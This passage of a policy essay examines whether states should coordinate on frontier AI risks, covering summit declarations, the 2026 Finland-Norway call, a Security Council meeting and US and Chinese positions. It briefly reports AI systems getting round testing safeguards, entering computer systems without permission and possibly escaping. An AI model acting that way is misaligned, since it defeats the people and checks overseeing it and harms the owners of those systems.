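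The more a state could gain by cheating, the more likely the checks must be to catch it. Suppose a state would lose 20 units if others caught it breaking an agreement and retaliated. If it would gain 5 by skipping a safety test, a 30 per cent chance of being caught deters it, because its expected loss is 6. If it would gain 18 by secretly building a forbidden system, the chance has to be above 90 per cent. Satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might already detect cheating well enough to support an agreement to test the largest models before release, but nobody has shown that they detect it well enough to support a ban on building those models.

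## Which governments accept the argument, and which reject it?

Nearly all governments say they must protect their citizens, and most say AI's risks cross borders. Governments disagree about premise 5, that national measures cannot contain those risks, and about how far cooperation should go. Some want an international institution, while others want only shared standards. The United States rejects any global regulator but is negotiating with China about AI incidents.

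Since 2023 governments have agreed on a series of joint texts, none of which obliges a state to regulate AI.

| Text | Who agreed | Main content | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Many AI risks are international | A shared scientific report |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Frontier AI could pose severe risks | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes |
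| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | AI should be open, inclusive and ethical | An observatory for AI's energy use |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | The General Assembly, without a vote | The UN needs scientific advice and regular talks on AI | A 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | AI should be secure and trustworthy | Voluntary projects |
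| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Companies should test models, and states should explore a new institution | Meetings of leaders and experts |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Common methods for evaluating frontier models | Promises by developers, including a way to shut models down |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | States should protect AI supply chains | Five planned working groups |

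At Bletchley, governments agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that cooperation is the best way to address them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*. This is premise 4 and a mild version of the second conclusion. At Seoul, ministers warned that frontier AI could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Governments and companies also planned to define risk thresholds at the next summit, in Paris, TVC News reported. But the Paris organisers shifted the emphasis from safety to AI adoption, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, and no thresholds emerged.

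The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson quoted by TVC News said the text was not clear enough about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. A refusal to sign therefore doesn't always mean that a government opposes cooperation. A signature can also mean very little, since both superpowers signed the New Delhi declaration partly because it committed them to nothing specific.

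### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and entering real computer systems without permission. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland makes three demands:

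1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

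Twenty-two leaders signed at first, from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He goes directly from premise 4 to the second conclusion, leaving out premise 5.

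The call places more demands on companies than on governments. Under it, companies should accept mandatory tests, but the text doesn't specify who would require them. Governments only have to "explore" an institution, which Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

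The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. None of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2025 has its headquarters in a signatory country, so the signatories are mostly asking other countries' companies to accept tests. The signatories do have some influence, because the Netherlands is home to ASML and the European Commission already enforces rules on frontier models.

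Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting in late October. Romania's foreign minister attended and offered his country's expertise. Experts from interested states will study possible international mechanisms. The attendance figure does not show that eleven more countries have signed the text, since a country can attend without endorsing it.

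On 9 November France launched its own declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which states premise 5 almost exactly in saying that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with France. All five had already signed the September call, so France was the only new government. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that ten companies also signed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not. The developers that signed promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting their models down. The French safety centre CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

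Britain and Japan both accept some cooperation, and Britain also wants common international standards. They took part in the discussions in Paris but did not join the six governments that signed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, wanted countries to share more information about risk assessment but said they could supervise models in different ways.

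A government that signs a declaration about safety may still want to compete. On 3 December Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told a conference that Europeans "can win this race and we want to win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The two positions are consistent as long as France would still accept a safety rule that slowed its own companies, but the Paris Call does not show whether it would.

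### The Security Council meeting

France also called the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, and France argued that AI belonged there because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and said that the international community must regulate it.

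Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger all humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future. Both also said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI, according to ABC News. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons. This is probably his easiest request to grant, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members from developing such weapons by any means, though it would be difficult to check what models can do.

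Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards for safe development. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, said that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, replied that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing its development or creating new global governance structures. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against dividing the world into technological camps and defended every country's right to choose its own AI.

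The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not impose limits on either of them. But the meeting showed that the two governments objected to different things.

### The American objection

Kratsios did not deny that governments are responsible for their people. According to MeriTalk, he told the Council, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and advised other governments to do the same for their own people. He accepts premise 1 and much of premise 3, but concludes that each country should make its own rules.

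The objection is strongest against a body with real power. Suppose an international agency forbids a model that would help American doctors. American voters cannot remove the agency's officials, and their representatives can only ask it to reconsider. Americans have the same problem if the agency permits a model they consider dangerous. By Hobbes's reasoning, a government would be wrong to give such an agency final authority over AI.

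However, a treaty need not take authority away from voters. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, and many treaties let members withdraw. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, an international court held that the right to make binding agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. The objection therefore hardly applies to an agreement to report accidents, though it does apply to an agency that can overrule its members.

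Accountability at home also does not prevent harm from abroad. Australians can vote out Anthony Albanese if they dislike how he handled the Medicare breach, but he had no authority over OpenAI's experiments. The people who could have regulated those experiments answer to American voters. If people should have a say in decisions about their safety, as Kratsios's reasoning implies, Australians have a legitimate complaint about relying on American rules. Congress has also not yet passed the legislation his argument depends on. The measures he listed were tests with developers, clearing houses for software weaknesses, and guidance on existing law.

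His second ground is innovation. In New Delhi in February he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to Telegraph India. A bad national rule does most of its damage in one country, and other countries can learn from it. If every country adopts the same bad rule, there is no better-governed country to compare against. This is a good reason to let countries try different rules where the harm is local, but a weaker one where one country's failed experiment could cause a pandemic elsewhere. It is also a weak reason to oppose sharing test methods, which would barely slow developers down.

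American officials also distrust their rivals. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said that a country in the lead should not "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than Epoch AI's average estimate of seven months. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has argued that this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. It is reasonable to fear that China might learn American secrets or break an agreement, and today's verification methods could not rule out cheating on a strict limit. But America could tell China that an AI agent has escaped without revealing how the agent works.

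The final ground for rejecting the argument is distrust of the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can only publish findings, but Kratsios worries about what could follow. He told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Some advocates do hope for such a progression, since a framework convention leaves room for stricter protocols later. But a government can normally refuse to join a new protocol, and distrust of the UN is not a reason to reject agreements made outside it.

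American policy has also changed with the president. Under Joe Biden, the United States signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul and led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024.

### What Washington agreed with Beijing and its partners

Two days after denouncing global control of AI at the General Assembly, Trump hosted Xi in Washington. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

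By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures. Bessent said the two sides would use their November talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The clearest result was on weapons, where Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of operation but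 is vaguer. Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation, or whether it is enough for an officer to approve a machine's choice within seconds.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The talks therefore produced a principle about military AI and a promise of guardrails, but the governments announced no rule for the companies that develop frontier models.

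Even so, the promise matters for the argument, because joint guardrails would be pointless if each country could deal with every important risk by itself. At the same summit, Trump again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He still seems willing to bargain with other states.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is another such bargain. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The State Department's announcement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), says that no nation can secure the foundations of the new technology alone, which is premise 5 applied to supply chains. The signatories want to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Stopping them could make it harder for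 a foreign developer to copy a model and remove its safeguards. But only one of the five proposed working groups, on security and resilience, seems likely to discuss dangers from AI itself.

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the call by Finland and Norway, so a government can support the American approach and a UN institution at the same time. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration later in November, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

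### China's position

In its public statements, China accepts more of the argument than the United States does. According to Courthouse News, its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said at Bletchley that AI must always remain under human control and that people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. He also said that every country, whatever its size, has a right to use AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

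There are reasons to doubt how much China's calls for cooperation would mean in practice. China wants access to advanced chips, so arguing for a universal right to AI also helps its case against American export controls. Its developers are behind, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed the leader. Its ambassador recommended open-source models to the Security Council. These are cheap for poorer countries to use, but no government can recall a dangerous one after its release. And if Anthropic was right about the hacking group it calls GTG-1002, the Chinese state sponsored a cyberattack that used AI while its diplomats were calling for cooperation.

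None of this proves that China is insincere. Governments often support principles that suit them, and the American defence of permissionless innovation suits the country with the leading companies. China also regulates AI at home, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. China's signatures on the summit texts are weak evidence of its intentions, because none of the texts required it to give anything up. It would be much stronger evidence if China required independent testing of Chinese open-weight models before publication. The September call asks this of all companies, and neither China nor the United States has signed it.

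China's view of sovereignty resembles the American one. Fu Cong wanted each country to choose its own technology, Kratsios wanted each to write its own laws, and neither government has offered to let an outside body overrule it. They might therefore agree more easily to exchange warnings or adopt matching national rules than to create an agency with its own powers.

### Should domestic rules come first?

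Some critics think international talks distract governments from using powers they already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, made this objection to the call by Finland and Norway. He argued that people are losing control of AI companies, not of a technology, and that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour.

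Spielkamp is largely right about accidents during development, which American authorities could do much to prevent on their own. His remedy would do much less about a dangerous model from a Chinese developer, and it offers little to Kenya or Singapore, which cannot imprison an American executive without American help.

National rules can also make an international agreement easier to reach. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and its companies then had less to lose from a treaty that bound their competitors. A government with its own system for reporting AI incidents would likewise have something to share with other governments. The objection is therefore a good reason to regulate at home before a treaty exists, but not a reason to avoid negotiating one, unless the same few officials have to do both jobs.

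### Countries with little say

For most poorer countries, the rules that matter most will be made elsewhere. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives, while only seven countries belonged to all of them. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign the September call at first, and no African or Latin American country initially signed either of the November declarations. The Elders want a more inclusive dialogue for this reason. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in New Delhi that a handful of countries or a few billionaires should not decide AI's future.

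This complaint is partly about fairness, since people who may suffer from a decision have a claim to influence it. It is also practical, because governments left out of the talks have less reason to enforce the rules. They may also have different priorities, which a negotiator from a rich country might overlook. For example, a clinic that cannot pay for a commercial model may depend on a free open-weight one, so a rule against publishing such models could harm it more than it would harm a hospital in Boston.

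But giving every country an equal part in every decision would make some agreements much harder to reach. The United States and China could agree quickly on how to warn each other, while a text acceptable to all 193 UN members might take years and contain very little. Participation could instead vary with the task. States that host frontier developers could negotiate limits on development among themselves, provided that they publish the results and give other countries prompt warnings. Every country could take part in the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. This would only partly answer poorer countries' complaint, because they would still have no vote on the limits.

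Coordination has other drawbacks. Officials who spend time on negotiations have less time to supervise companies. The Paris Call names five earlier efforts that it builds on, and a small ministry could hardly follow all of them closely. Sharing information about a model's weaknesses gives hackers more places to steal that information from. A common standard may also be weaker than the best national one, and replacing it may require everyone's agreement.

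These burdens grow with the ambition of an agreement, but separate arrangements also take a lot of work. If 20 countries each wanted an incident-reporting agreement with every other, they would need 190 bilateral agreements, while a single text could cover them all. Coordination will often save work on simple tasks that many countries share.

### What the public wants

Surveys from several countries show broad support for regulating AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. When asked who should regulate it, roughly three-quarters favoured international laws, slightly more than favoured regulation by national governments. People could support both, so the result doesn't show that they would choose an international regulator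 over their own government. They also didn't have to give anything up to approve of a law in a survey.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Support for the rules was also close to 80 per cent among Republicans, which makes it hard to claim that American voters prefer speed. But the question was about American rules, so someone who agreed with Kratsios about global regulators could also have chosen the rules.

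The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. These figures give some support to the view that rules should come from people's own governments. An agreement negotiated only by Washington and Beijing would face a problem, because much of the public elsewhere trusts neither to regulate AI well. All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.
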